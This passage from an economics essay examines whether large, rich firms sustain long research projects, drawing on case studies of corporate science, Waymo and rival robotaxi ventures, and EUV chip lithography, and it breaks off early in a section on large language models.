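Companies were withdrawing from scientific research by the 1980s. Arora and colleagues attribute this to changes in what firms chose to do, and not simply to changes in firm size or industry mix. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) offers one explanation. The study matched 800,000 papers published by listed American companies between 1980 and 2015 with the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it in theirs. Both kinds of use increased over the period, but rivals' use increased faster.

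Ashish Arora gives several other reasons in *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, a Fuqua School of Business interview. Universities grew after the Second World War, so companies could get more of their science from outside. Government purchases helped company laboratories develop technologies such as the laser and the microprocessor during the Cold War, but this support later declined in some industries. He thinks antitrust cases had mixed effects because they encouraged dominant firms to look for new markets but could also reduce the profits that paid for research.

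Arora thinks most companies acted rationally when they cut back on research, but that the economy lost something. Start-ups have taken over much of the work of turning university science into products. He considers them well suited to software and medicines but not to fields such as advanced materials, where the technology and the market are both uncertain and development is slow. He cites Google's machine translation, which brought together linguists, software engineers and chip designers, as research that a start-up could hardly have managed. Start-ups may also suffer if large companies employ no scientists, because those companies then find it harder to judge which start-ups to buy or work with.

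If Arora is right, the largest firms can do some long projects that start-ups can't, but their size doesn't make them want to. Many of the firms that cut their research were still large, but the share of its benefits they could keep had changed, and so had the amount of science they could get from others.

### What patents and papers miss

None of these studies follows a project from start to finish, so they can't show how long a firm was willing to lose money on it. A novel patent doesn't have to come from a long project. Nike's wireless system went on sale in 2006, the year Nike applied for the patent. A company might also spend fifteen years making a known idea cheap and reliable without combining two patent groups for the first time.

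Novelty is also a weak sign of value. Choi and colleagues found that the stock market valued novel patents about 2% more highly than others, but the difference was no longer clear when they compared patents from the same technical field and year. Novel patents received about 0.7 more citations over five years than other patents, which averaged 5.5.

The five-year limit on follow-ons can make slow technologies look less important than they are. If a company patents an essential component in the third year of a fifteen-year project, and other firms become interested only when the product starts to sell, the study would count no follow-ons. A quick improvement to a phone could look like a great success.

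Braguinsky and colleagues point to evidence that firms file many patents for strategic reasons and never use them, which would exaggerate the output of firms with large legal departments. Unpatented process improvements have the opposite effect, because patent counts miss them. Small firms may also under-report their research spending, which would make them look more productive than they are in comparisons of patents per research dollar. Clancy and Dyèvre consider this under-reporting plausible but know of no evidence for it.

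Publication records have a similar problem, because a company that worries about rivals may stop publishing scientific papers but continue the research. Company science could therefore have declined less since the 1980s than company publishing did, particularly in the fields where rivals were paying the most attention.

Patents and papers are also poor evidence of who paid for the work. A patent names the company that applied for it, even if a government contract covered the cost, and a paper lists the author's employer. Neither shows whether another funder would have paid instead. Patent counts are a poor measure of success too, because a company that gives up on a project after fifteen years may have as many patents as one that succeeds.

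## Autonomous driving

The American government provided the first money for autonomous driving. Google started building a self-driving car in 2009. That project is now Waymo, a robotaxi company controlled by Google's parent, Alphabet, and after seventeen years neither company has reported a profit from it. GM, Ford, Volkswagen, Uber and Apple paid for similar projects and then stopped. Comparing the owners that kept paying with those that quit is a fair test of whether an owner's size helps a project last.

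### The DARPA races

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should run without a crew by 2015. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, organised a series of races to speed up development. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won the $2 million prize. The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles. Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon first and Stanford second.

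DARPA paid only $5.5 million in prizes for its driverless-car races, plus up to $1 million each to eleven of the 2007 teams. Universities and sponsors covered most of the teams' remaining costs. The races also produced a key part, a spinning laser scanner invented by David Hall, a loudspeaker maker who had entered the early races. Most of the 2007 finishers used one.

Google hired its team from these races. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's entry, ran the project. He brought in Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-driving motorcycle. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on Stanford's 2007 car, is now one of Waymo's two chief executives.

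Volkswagen and GM could have done what Google did. Volkswagen had supplied Stanford's winning car in 2005 and worked on it with the team, and GM had sponsored Carnegie Mellon's 2007 winner. Both companies had far higher sales than Google, but neither hired the researchers and funded them for years. GM had a good reason not to, since it went bankrupt in June 2009.

### Who paid for Waymo

According to a court filing in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015. That is roughly $160 million a year, or between 1% and 2% of Google's profit over the period. A group of venture capital funds could have raised that much money, but waiting for a return would have been harder for them. A fund that started in 2009 would normally have had to pay back its investors by about 2019, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix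 only in October 2020. The fund would have needed to sell its stake before Waymo had much of a business.

Alphabet has not published Waymo's costs since 2015. The table shows the early spending and the money that Waymo has raised since.

| Date | Amount | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | about $1.1 billion | Google |
| March–May 2020 | $3 billion | Alphabet and Waymo's first outside investors |
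| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | Alphabet and outside investors |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Alphabet (lead) and outside investors |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | about 80% from Alphabet |
| October 2026 | $5 billion (loan) | Pimco, Blackstone, Sixth Street and ten other lenders |

The four rounds of share sales total about $27 billion. Alphabet dominated at least the last two. In July 2024, it promised Waymo $5 billion over several years, and it led that October's round, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding to expand autonomous ride-hailing service* (2024).

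In its results for the end of 2025, Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that it had funded the "significant majority" of the February 2026 round, which valued Waymo at $126 billion. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) names three outside firms, Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, as the leaders, but a lead investor usually negotiates the price and doesn't have to provide most of the money. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) puts Alphabet's part at $13 billion. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March records $3.2 billion from selling stakes in companies it controls. That figure isn't specific to Waymo, but if all of it came from the $16 billion round, Alphabet's part would be $12.8 billion, close to Bloomberg's number.

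Outsiders paid about $3 billion for roughly 2.5% of Waymo, and that purchase set the valuation of the whole company. The other investors are less independent than they look, because they include GV and CapitalG, which are Alphabet's own investment funds. The round is decent evidence that some well-informed investors believe in Waymo, but weak evidence that they would have bought the whole company at that price.

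The October loan was Waymo's first debt, and it provides a rare direct measure of the cost of outside money. The interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina (2026), *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. On $5 billion, that margin comes to about $263 million a year. Alphabet pays only 0.52 points above its benchmark on floating-rate notes due in 2028. If the two benchmarks are the same, Alphabet could have borrowed the money and passed it on to Waymo for about $237 million a year less, though the comparison is rough because the two debts may differ in length and terms. After seventeen years of work, Waymo still faces the gap Hall and Lerner describe between the cost of inside and outside money.

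Alphabet let Waymo pay the higher rate anyway. It may want lenders to carry some of the risk, or to prepare Waymo to operate without its parent. When Waymo was seeking only $2 billion to $3 billion, a source quoted by Octus, a credit news service, called the loan one of the largest attempted by a company losing money before interest, tax and depreciation. Lenders would very likely have refused such a loan in 2012.

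### Where Waymo stands

Waymo operates in 15 American cities according to Hong, but Aguilar Prieto (2026) counts 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In February 2026 the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said it would pass one million a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

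Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million weekly rides. It announced 500,000 in late March, and on 17 November a spokesperson still said "over half a million", according to FutureSearch's forecast *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*. The real number has probably grown since March, and FutureSearch estimates that it is between 550,000 and 700,000. Waymo also has too few cars. It had about 4,000 in October, so 500,000 weekly rides would mean roughly 125 per car. At that rate, a million rides would take 8,000 cars. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will use part of the loan to buy them, as Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

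Adding cars does little good if they drive around empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) draws on filings with the state's utilities regulator. Waymo gave a record 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, but 47.9% of its miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing new areas. Waymo's staff also had to help the cars remotely about four times per 100 rides.

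California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" there. On 5 November three of the cars had driven into a construction zone in the state, and the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in all five markets that had them. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zones. The company had already suspended freeway driving once in 2026, from May until the end of July. The California ban lasts until Waymo satisfies the state that it has fixed the problem, however much money the company has.

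Waymo's overall safety record is much better than this suggests. The company reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. Hubbard found that Waymo's collisions in California, counting even the slightest contact, fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, although its cars drove 18% more miles.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how much money Waymo is losing because Alphabet reports it within Other Bets. That division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. It also includes the internet provider GFiber, the drone delivery company Wing and the laboratory X, among others listed in Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. GFiber and Waymo bring in most of the revenue, but Alphabet doesn't publish the split. Waymo accounts for some of the division's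 biggest costs. Of the $3.6 billion that Other Bets lost in the last quarter of 2025, $2.1 billion was a charge for employee pay connected with Waymo.

Even reaching the target of a million rides a week would not quickly end the losses at Other Bets. Assuming an average fare of $20, those rides would bring in about $1 billion a year, while Other Bets now loses about $2 billion a quarter.

### The large firms that quit

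GM came closest to matching Waymo. In 2016 it bought Cruise, a three-year-old start-up, and by 2022 Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. GM ended the robotaxi project in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It expected the decision to save over $1 billion a year.

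GM had enough money to announce a $10 billion share buyback in November 2023, the month after the suspension. But its profit margin was narrow, which made Cruise's losses harder for GM to bear than the losses of Other Bets are for Alphabet. In 2016, when it bought Cruise, GM had sales of $166 billion to Alphabet's $90 billion but made about half as much profit. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, close to a fifth of what the rest of GM earned before interest and tax. Other Bets costs Alphabet about 5% of its operating profit.

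Ford promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. Volkswagen later put in $2.6 billion in money and assets, after which the two companies held equal stakes. By May 2022, Argo had cars driving in Miami and Austin with no one at the wheel. But it needed more money and failed to attract new investors, and neither parent wanted to fund it alone, so they closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off, and moved its effort to driver-assistance systems, which it could sell much sooner. Volkswagen continued its self-driving work with an outside supplier. Argo's technology was behind Waymo's but not hopeless. Its weakness was having two owners, either of which could end the project by refusing to pay.

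Uber had the strongest commercial reason to build a robotaxi, since drivers take most of what passengers pay. It started in 2015 by hiring about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber kept going, with $1 billion from Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's investment fund, but the whole company lost $8.5 billion in 2019, and then the pandemic cut demand for rides. In December 2020 it handed the unit to Aurora, a start-up that Urmson had co-founded, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. This is the one case where a shortage of internal finance explains the exit. Uber still has a role in robotaxis because it already had the customers, and Waymo now offers some of its rides through Uber's app.

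Apple had more cash than any of them. It worked on a car from about 2014 to February 2024, reportedly at a cost of more than $10 billion, and never showed one to the public. The project's leaders changed repeatedly, and its plan alternated between a fully self-driving car and an electric car with driver assistance. By the end, Apple had reportedly given up on full self-driving for the first model and delayed the car to 2028. Apple could have afforded another decade of work, but it had no car business to build on and had made too little technical progress to justify continuing, so stopping was probably a good decision.

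In November 2022, a few weeks after Argo closed, the hedge fund TCI also urged Alphabet in a letter to cut Waymo's losses dramatically, pointing to Ford and Volkswagen as examples. Waymo cut about 8% of its staff in early 2023 and shelved its self-driving trucks that July. Alphabet, whose founders could outvote TCI, kept the robotaxis. If Alphabet had quit as the carmakers did, Waymo would have ended nearly four years before it got its first loan from outside lenders.

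All the parent companies were large, but the four exits had different causes. Uber was short of cash, Argo had no owner willing to fund it alone, Apple lacked a working car, and GM decided after a serious safety failure that its money was better spent elsewhere.

### Tesla, Amazon and the Chinese firms

Reuters names Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as Waymo's main American rivals. Tesla has avoided much of the funding problem by selling the unfinished product. For years its customers have paid thousands of dollars each for driver assistance that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, although they still have to watch the road, and their driving gives Tesla data. An owner needs less patience when a long project earns money along the way, but the project then depends on customers who will pay for something the company has only promised. Many of Tesla's customers waited years for a car that still couldn't drive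 itself. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

Zoox is better evidence that rich firms make such projects possible. It started in 2014 as an independent company to design a new vehicle with no steering wheel, and raised close to $1 billion. In 2020 it ran short of money and sold itself to Amazon for a reported $1.2 billion. It might well have closed without a rich buyer. Zoox began giving free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025.

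In China, the search company Baidu was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, the same number Waymo had reported that April. Baidu's sales are about a tenth of GM's. Two much smaller Chinese firms have also survived. WeRide listed its shares in New York in October 2024, after Pony AI had filed to do the same (Fortune, 2024). By late 2025, Pony had more than 900 robotaxis and WeRide had about 750. Pony, which started in 2016, had raised less than $3 billion by then, about a tenth of the equity Waymo has raised.

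Pony's record is evidence against the view that only a very large company can develop autonomous vehicles, but it isn't decisive. Engineers and vehicles cost less in China, and Pony's founders had worked at Baidu, so a larger company had already paid for some of their training. Pony was also still losing money. But outside investors funded it for nearly a decade and let it go public before it made a profit. Aurora has also survived on outside money since 2017. It began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

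### How much earlier did robotaxis arrive?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. Cruise and Baidu followed in 2022, and Pony began charging for fully driverless rides in Beijing in 2023. Judging by those dates, without Waymo the public would have waited less than two years longer for a driverless service from a large firm and about three years longer for one from a small firm. At a 5% discount rate, a three-year delay reduces the present value of the benefit by about 14%.

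That estimate of Google's contribution is too low because Google also influenced its rivals. In October 2010, Google revealed that its cars had already covered 140,000 miles with people ready to take over, which gave others reason to think the problem might be solvable. Several of its engineers left to start competitors, including Urmson, who co-founded Aurora, and Bryan Salesky, who co-founded Argo. GM might not have bought Cruise if it hadn't been worried about Google. Without Google, the others would probably have started later and learned more slowly. They might have taken five more years, though two or eight is also plausible.

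Alphabet's money clearly kept its self-driving project going through the years after the DARPA races, when there was nothing to sell, and again in 2022 and 2023, when other owners were leaving the field. A venture capital fund would have struggled to support the project through the first period. A government could in principle have funded the work, and DARPA already had the contacts, but DARPA stopped holding the races in 2007 and no other agency took over on anything like Google's scale.

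It is still unclear whether the investment was a good one. For investors to earn 10% a year on a $126 billion valuation, Waymo would eventually need a profit of about $12.6 billion a year. At a profit of $5 per ride, that would take about 48 million rides a week, nearly 100 times its current number.

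## Advanced chip fabrication

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips. The technology took more than thirty years to go from the first images to the first product. Large, rich companies paid for much of that work, but none paid for it alone. Governments, rival chipmakers and ASML all put in money at different stages. ASML, a Dutch machine maker, is now the only company that sells EUV machines.

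The factories that use these machines cost far more than the research did, but they start earning within a few years. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest maker of advanced chips, can pay for them out of its current profits.

### Why chipmakers needed a new kind of light

A chip factory builds billions of tiny switches, called transistors, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In a step called lithography, a machine projects light from a patterned plate, or mask, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up the circuit in layers. Smaller transistors let a chip do more computing with less power.

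The smallest detail that a machine can print in one pass is roughly

k × λ ÷ NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the rest of the process. The best machines before EUV used a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an NA of 1.35, which gives 143k. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the first machines had an NA of 0.33, which gives 41k. For the same k, EUV therefore prints details about 3.5 times finer.

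Engineers can get finer patterns from the older light by printing one layer in several passes, but each pass takes time and may add defects. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that a "7-nanometre" chip needs 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV.

EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it. The machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so about 1.4% is left after twelve of them (0.7¹²). The light source therefore has to be extremely bright. ASML's source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin every second.

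Prices rose as EUV machines became more complex. In 2001 ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon quoted $15 million to $20 million for a future machine. The first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010, and the latest type costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). A factory also needs new inspection equipment, a lot of electricity and blank masks at about $100,000 each. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering counted only five companies using EUV in volume production: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory-chip makers SK hynix and Micron.

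### From the first images to a consortium of rivals

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, produced the first EUV images in the mid-1980s and presented them in 1986 to an audience that mostly didn't believe him. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* reports that NTT was more interested in other kinds of lithography but let him continue with about five colleagues. This is a small point in favour of large firms, since a start-up with one product could hardly have allowed it.

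American researchers had a similar reception. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, asked the US government for support in 1986, and reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print such small features. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, took up Kinoshita's idea and proposed a complete system in 1988. Their first presentation also went badly. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a manager from Bell Labs called a week later and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund the work. Fred Bijkerk produced the Netherlands' first EUV images in 1990.

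NTT produced the first EUV images, though the US government paid for much of the early development. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, gave the American laboratories too much credit when they told Congress that the Department of Energy's laboratories had created EUV in the late 1980s as part of a missile defence programme.

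Intel, then the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. A few years later the Department of Energy cut its budget and stopped funding its EUV programme. Intel paid to keep the research teams together and looked for partners. The search took at least half a year, according to Dunn's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*.

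In 1997 Intel and two competitors, AMD and Motorola, set up a company called EUV LLC. It agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years, which covered the whole cost of their EUV research. (Sandia Lab News, published by one of the laboratories, puts the value of the venture at $300 million.) The members got the rights to the resulting inventions. Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon joined later.

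Intel could have afforded the $83 million a year by itself, since that was 1.2% of its 1997 profit of $6.9 billion. But it would have had trouble keeping the benefits to itself. A machine maker that sold only to Intel would probably have had too few sales to cover its own research, so Intel needed its competitors to buy the same machines. Since they would benefit anyway, it made sense to ask them to pay.

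The consortium expected to have a machine ready for factories in 2004, but the first products didn't reach customers until 2019. At a 10% discount rate, $250 million spent in 1997 has to bring in about $2 billion in 2019 to break even. A venture capital fund would have had to close long before then. The chipmakers could wait because they wanted better machines for their own factories and didn't need the consortium itself to make a profit.

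The table shows some of the main payments, and most of the figures come from VerWey. It leaves out the Japanese and European public programmes and most of the machine makers' own research spending.

| Years | Who paid | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2005 | DARPA | about $1 billion | advanced lithography |
| from 1992 | Intel | $200 million | its own EUV research |
| from 1997 | EUV LLC | $250 million | EUV research at three national laboratories |
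| early 2000s | Intel | $110 million | Nikon bonds and a stake in Cymer, which made light sources |
| 2012–2017 | Intel, TSMC and Samsung | €1.38 billion | ASML's research |
| 2013 | ASML | about $2.5 billion | buying Cymer |

### ASML and its customers

ASML started in 1984 as a joint venture between the Dutch electronics company Philips and a maker of chip equipment. When ASML began its EUV programme in 1997, Nikon had about half of the world market for lithography machines. In 1998 ASML formed a research group with the German optics company Zeiss and Britain's Oxford Instruments, with part of the funding from the European Commission. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999.

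ASML at first hedged between EUV and a rival method that used electron beams, which it was developing through a joint venture. It closed the venture in early 2001, then gave a small team "modest resources" to build an EUV prototype, which took until 2006. ASML delivered its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010.

The light source caused the longest delay. ASML needed about 250 watts of EUV light for a machine to process enough wafers per hour to earn back its price. Cymer did not get above 10 watts until around 2013. Many experts had given up by then. In 2005, the year DARPA ended its lithography programme, one conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV".

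In 2012 ASML asked its three biggest customers to invest in it. Intel agreed to buy 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for €3.85 billion in total. They also promised €1.38 billion for research over five years, some of it for machines that could handle larger wafers. *Samsung completes ASML's EUV investment program* (2012) reports that the shares carried no votes except in unusual circumstances, and that every chipmaker would be able to buy the resulting technology.

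ASML passed the €3.85 billion on to its existing shareholders, which a company in serious trouble would be unlikely to do, although VerWey describes ASML as short of cash at the time. The research money was the €1.38 billion, which came to about €276 million a year, nearly half of ASML's research budget for 2012.

By September 2012, the customers had also made a paper gain of about €1.6 billion on their stakes, more than they had promised for research. They had paid just under €40 a share, and the shares were trading at about €57.

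ASML's customers were well placed to fund this work. An outside investor would have struggled to tell whether the light source would ever be bright enough, but Intel, TSMC and Samsung had engineers who could judge the machines. They would also benefit from using EUV even if ASML never made much profit on it. The scheme therefore avoided much of the information problem that makes outside funding for research expensive.

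Samsung released the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had run ASML's programme from the start, admitted that he had once predicted that volume production would start in 2006.

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research, so it paid more of the cost than any one customer. It could do this because it had a profitable business in older machines, which supports the argument for internal finance. The case is weaker evidence that size matters, because ASML's sales in 2012 were only about a ninth of Intel's.

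### Was concentration a cause or a result?

ASML gained its monopoly at the end of the project. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market in the mid-1990s, and both had EUV programmes. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, as costs kept rising. ASML had therefore worked on EUV for over a decade with no assurance that it would be the only seller. It started without the protection from competitors that Schumpeter thought many large plans needed.

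Government decisions also reduced the number of sellers. Nikon and other equipment makers supported EUV LLC at its launch, but American politicians worried about handing publicly funded technology to Japan. The US government stopped the consortium from licensing the technology to Japanese suppliers, which the consortium's former head later wrote had prevented a competitive market from developing. The government let ASML in after the company promised to build an American factory and buy 55% of its components in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines.

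Concentration among chipmakers did help to pay for EUV, through Intel's dominance in processors. World chip sales fell by 32% in 2001, and many companies had to cut their research, but Intel was still very profitable. It bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV, and invested $20 million in Cymer to keep it going. This is the best evidence in this history for Schumpeter's view that a protected firm can carry research through a bad period.

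It is harder to say how much later EUV would have arrived without Intel. The Department of Energy could have afforded $83 million a year, about half a percent of its budget, but it had decided to stop funding the research. The Japanese and European consortia started in 1998, after Intel's, and might have moved more slowly without it. The public would have lost little from a short delay, because the older deep-ultraviolet light remained usable for longer than expected, and TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with it in 2018.

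### TSMC and Intel

Taiwan's government took much of the early risk on TSMC after two of the industry's richest companies, Intel and Texas Instruments, declined to invest. Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed. The government provided about 48% of the starting capital and Philips about 28%, and the government pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to supply much of the rest. TSMC also took over technology and staff from a state research institute.

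TSMC no longer needs that kind of help. It plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Zhang Yaqi's (2026) Chinese-language account of its October earnings call. From July to September, its operations brought in about NT$920 billion (New Taiwan dollars), and it spent NT$443 billion, or about 48% of that, on capital expenditure. At the end of September, it held about $126 billion in cash and securities.

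Much of this spending is less risky than its size suggests. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that the company could see its customers' production plans several years ahead. Most of the growth comes from AI data centres, and TSMC sends its own staff to check that American ones are being built and have enough power. Its newest process, 2-nanometre, went into volume production in late 2025 and accounted for 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Customers can still change their plans, but a factory that starts earning this soon requires much less patience from its owner than EUV did.

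Intel had far more money than TSMC when EUV was in development, and it paid about 60% of the research money in the 2012 scheme. But in the mid-2010s, when EUV was still unreliable, Intel decided to make its next generation of chips with the older light. That process was due around 2016 but reached volume production only in 2019. By then TSMC and Samsung were selling chips made with EUV, which Intel did not produce in volume until 2023.

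Intel wasn't short of cash during the delay. It spent about $38 billion on buybacks from 2018 to 2020. At $150 million each, that would have paid for more than 250 EUV machines, while ASML had shipped only 100 to all its customers by the end of 2020. (ASML couldn't have built that many in time, so Intel would have had to order years earlier.)

The main cause was probably a technical misjudgement, which better access to money would not have prevented. Intel's position in the market may have made the problem worse. Its sales set records in each of those three years even though its factories were falling behind, so it had less reason to hurry than a firm that was losing customers. This resembles the replacement effect, but we can't separate complacency from bad engineering decisions using evidence from a single company.

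Cost spreading also favoured TSMC. Intel mostly made its own processors and had missed the market for phone chips. TSMC made chips for Apple, AMD, Nvidia and hundreds of others, so it could apply each improvement to more products. Its advantage came from how much output used the technology, as Cohen and Klepper's model predicts.

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel, which had once paid for research that the government no longer wanted to fund, was now getting government help paying for its factories.

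### The next generation of EUV

ASML's newest machines, called High NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula above lets them print details about 1.7 times finer. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use them in volume production in 2025. Intel was the first to do so, in July 2026. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) reports that ten machines were operating at four customers in September, with three more on the way.

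Intel now uses High NA EUV machines to print a few layers of some of its laptop processors. ASML (2026) reported jointly with Intel that Intel has processed more than a million wafers on these machines, including wafers for tests and research. But Intel can print the same layers on its older EUV machines, so it doesn't yet depend on the new ones.

TSMC has been slower to adopt High NA EUV machines. It earlier called them too expensive, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months*. In September 2026 it said it would use them in volume production from 2030, while ASML (2026) announced that Samsung would use them for memory chips by 2028. Wei told analysts that the technology would be mature and its cost acceptable by 2030, and that adopting it later than competitors would not put TSMC at a disadvantage.

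TSMC could buy these machines more easily than any of its competitors, but it has chosen to wait while Intel deals with the early problems. Intel is trying to catch up and has more to gain from going first. This fits the studies in which challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than leaders. So the richest firm in an industry won't necessarily be the one that pays to prove a new technology.

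The companies are again working together on the parts that none wants to develop alone. High NA machines print a smaller area at a time, so a large chip may need two exposures that line up exactly. Masks twice as long would solve this and could raise a machine's output by 40%, but every supplier of masks and mask equipment would have to change its products. In September, ASML and TSMC announced a joint effort to have a pilot line by 2031 and full production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Samsung has joined the effort, and Intel had already been promoting larger masks for more than three years. Wei said that cooperation made possible what "no single company could achieve alone".

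### Rapidus and Terafab

Japan is testing whether a government can pay for a new advanced chipmaker. Rapidus, founded in 2022, has eight corporate backers, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, but most of its money comes from the state. By June 2026 the government had provided ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to TechNews' report on the Japanese government's investment in Rapidus (2026; in Chinese). Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports that Rapidus had raised about ¥425 billion by selling shares. At least ¥150 billion of that also came from the state, so private investors have put in at most ¥275 billion, about a tenth of the government's contribution.

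In October Japan's industry ministry said it would invest another ¥400 billion in Rapidus by fiscal 2029 (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026)). But TSMC spends as much in about three months as Japan had given Rapidus by June.

Rapidus has an EUV machine running in its Hokkaido factory, has made a prototype 2-nanometre transistor, and plans volume production in 2027. But in July 2026 it still had no customer committed to buying in volume, although it was talking to about 60 (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). TSMC, by contrast, builds factories for customers whose plans it already knows. The Japanese government can provide the cash that a large firm would have, but it can't easily provide customers like these.

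Terafab is a similar, privately funded attempt. SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, want to build a chip factory near Houston, Texas, whose first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined in April 2026 to contribute its expertise. Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* that SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate how much each would spend.

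Musk also held talks with TSMC, but the two sides publicly disagreed about who would run the factory. On 7 October Musk said that his companies would build and operate Terafab, and that TSMC might rent part of it. A week later Wei confirmed the talks but insisted that any factory TSMC took part in "has to be run by TSMC". Musk's companies can probably raise the money for a building and machines, though they may have to wait for the machines. ASML's customers were already trying to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Experience in running such a factory at a profit is harder to buy, and TSMC was not offering to share it on Musk's terms.

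## Large language models

Large language models took even longer to develop than EUV machines, and universities sustained most of the research in the years before it paid off. A large language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. Google published the design that nearly all these models use, but a much smaller organisation, OpenAI, released the first chatbot to attract a mass audience. By 2026 the computing cost so much that some of the world's richest companies were borrowing to pay for it.

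### The slow years in universities

Language models are a kind of neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network in 1958 with money from the US Navy. In 1986 three university researchers, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed that backpropagation, a method developers still use, could train networks with several layers.

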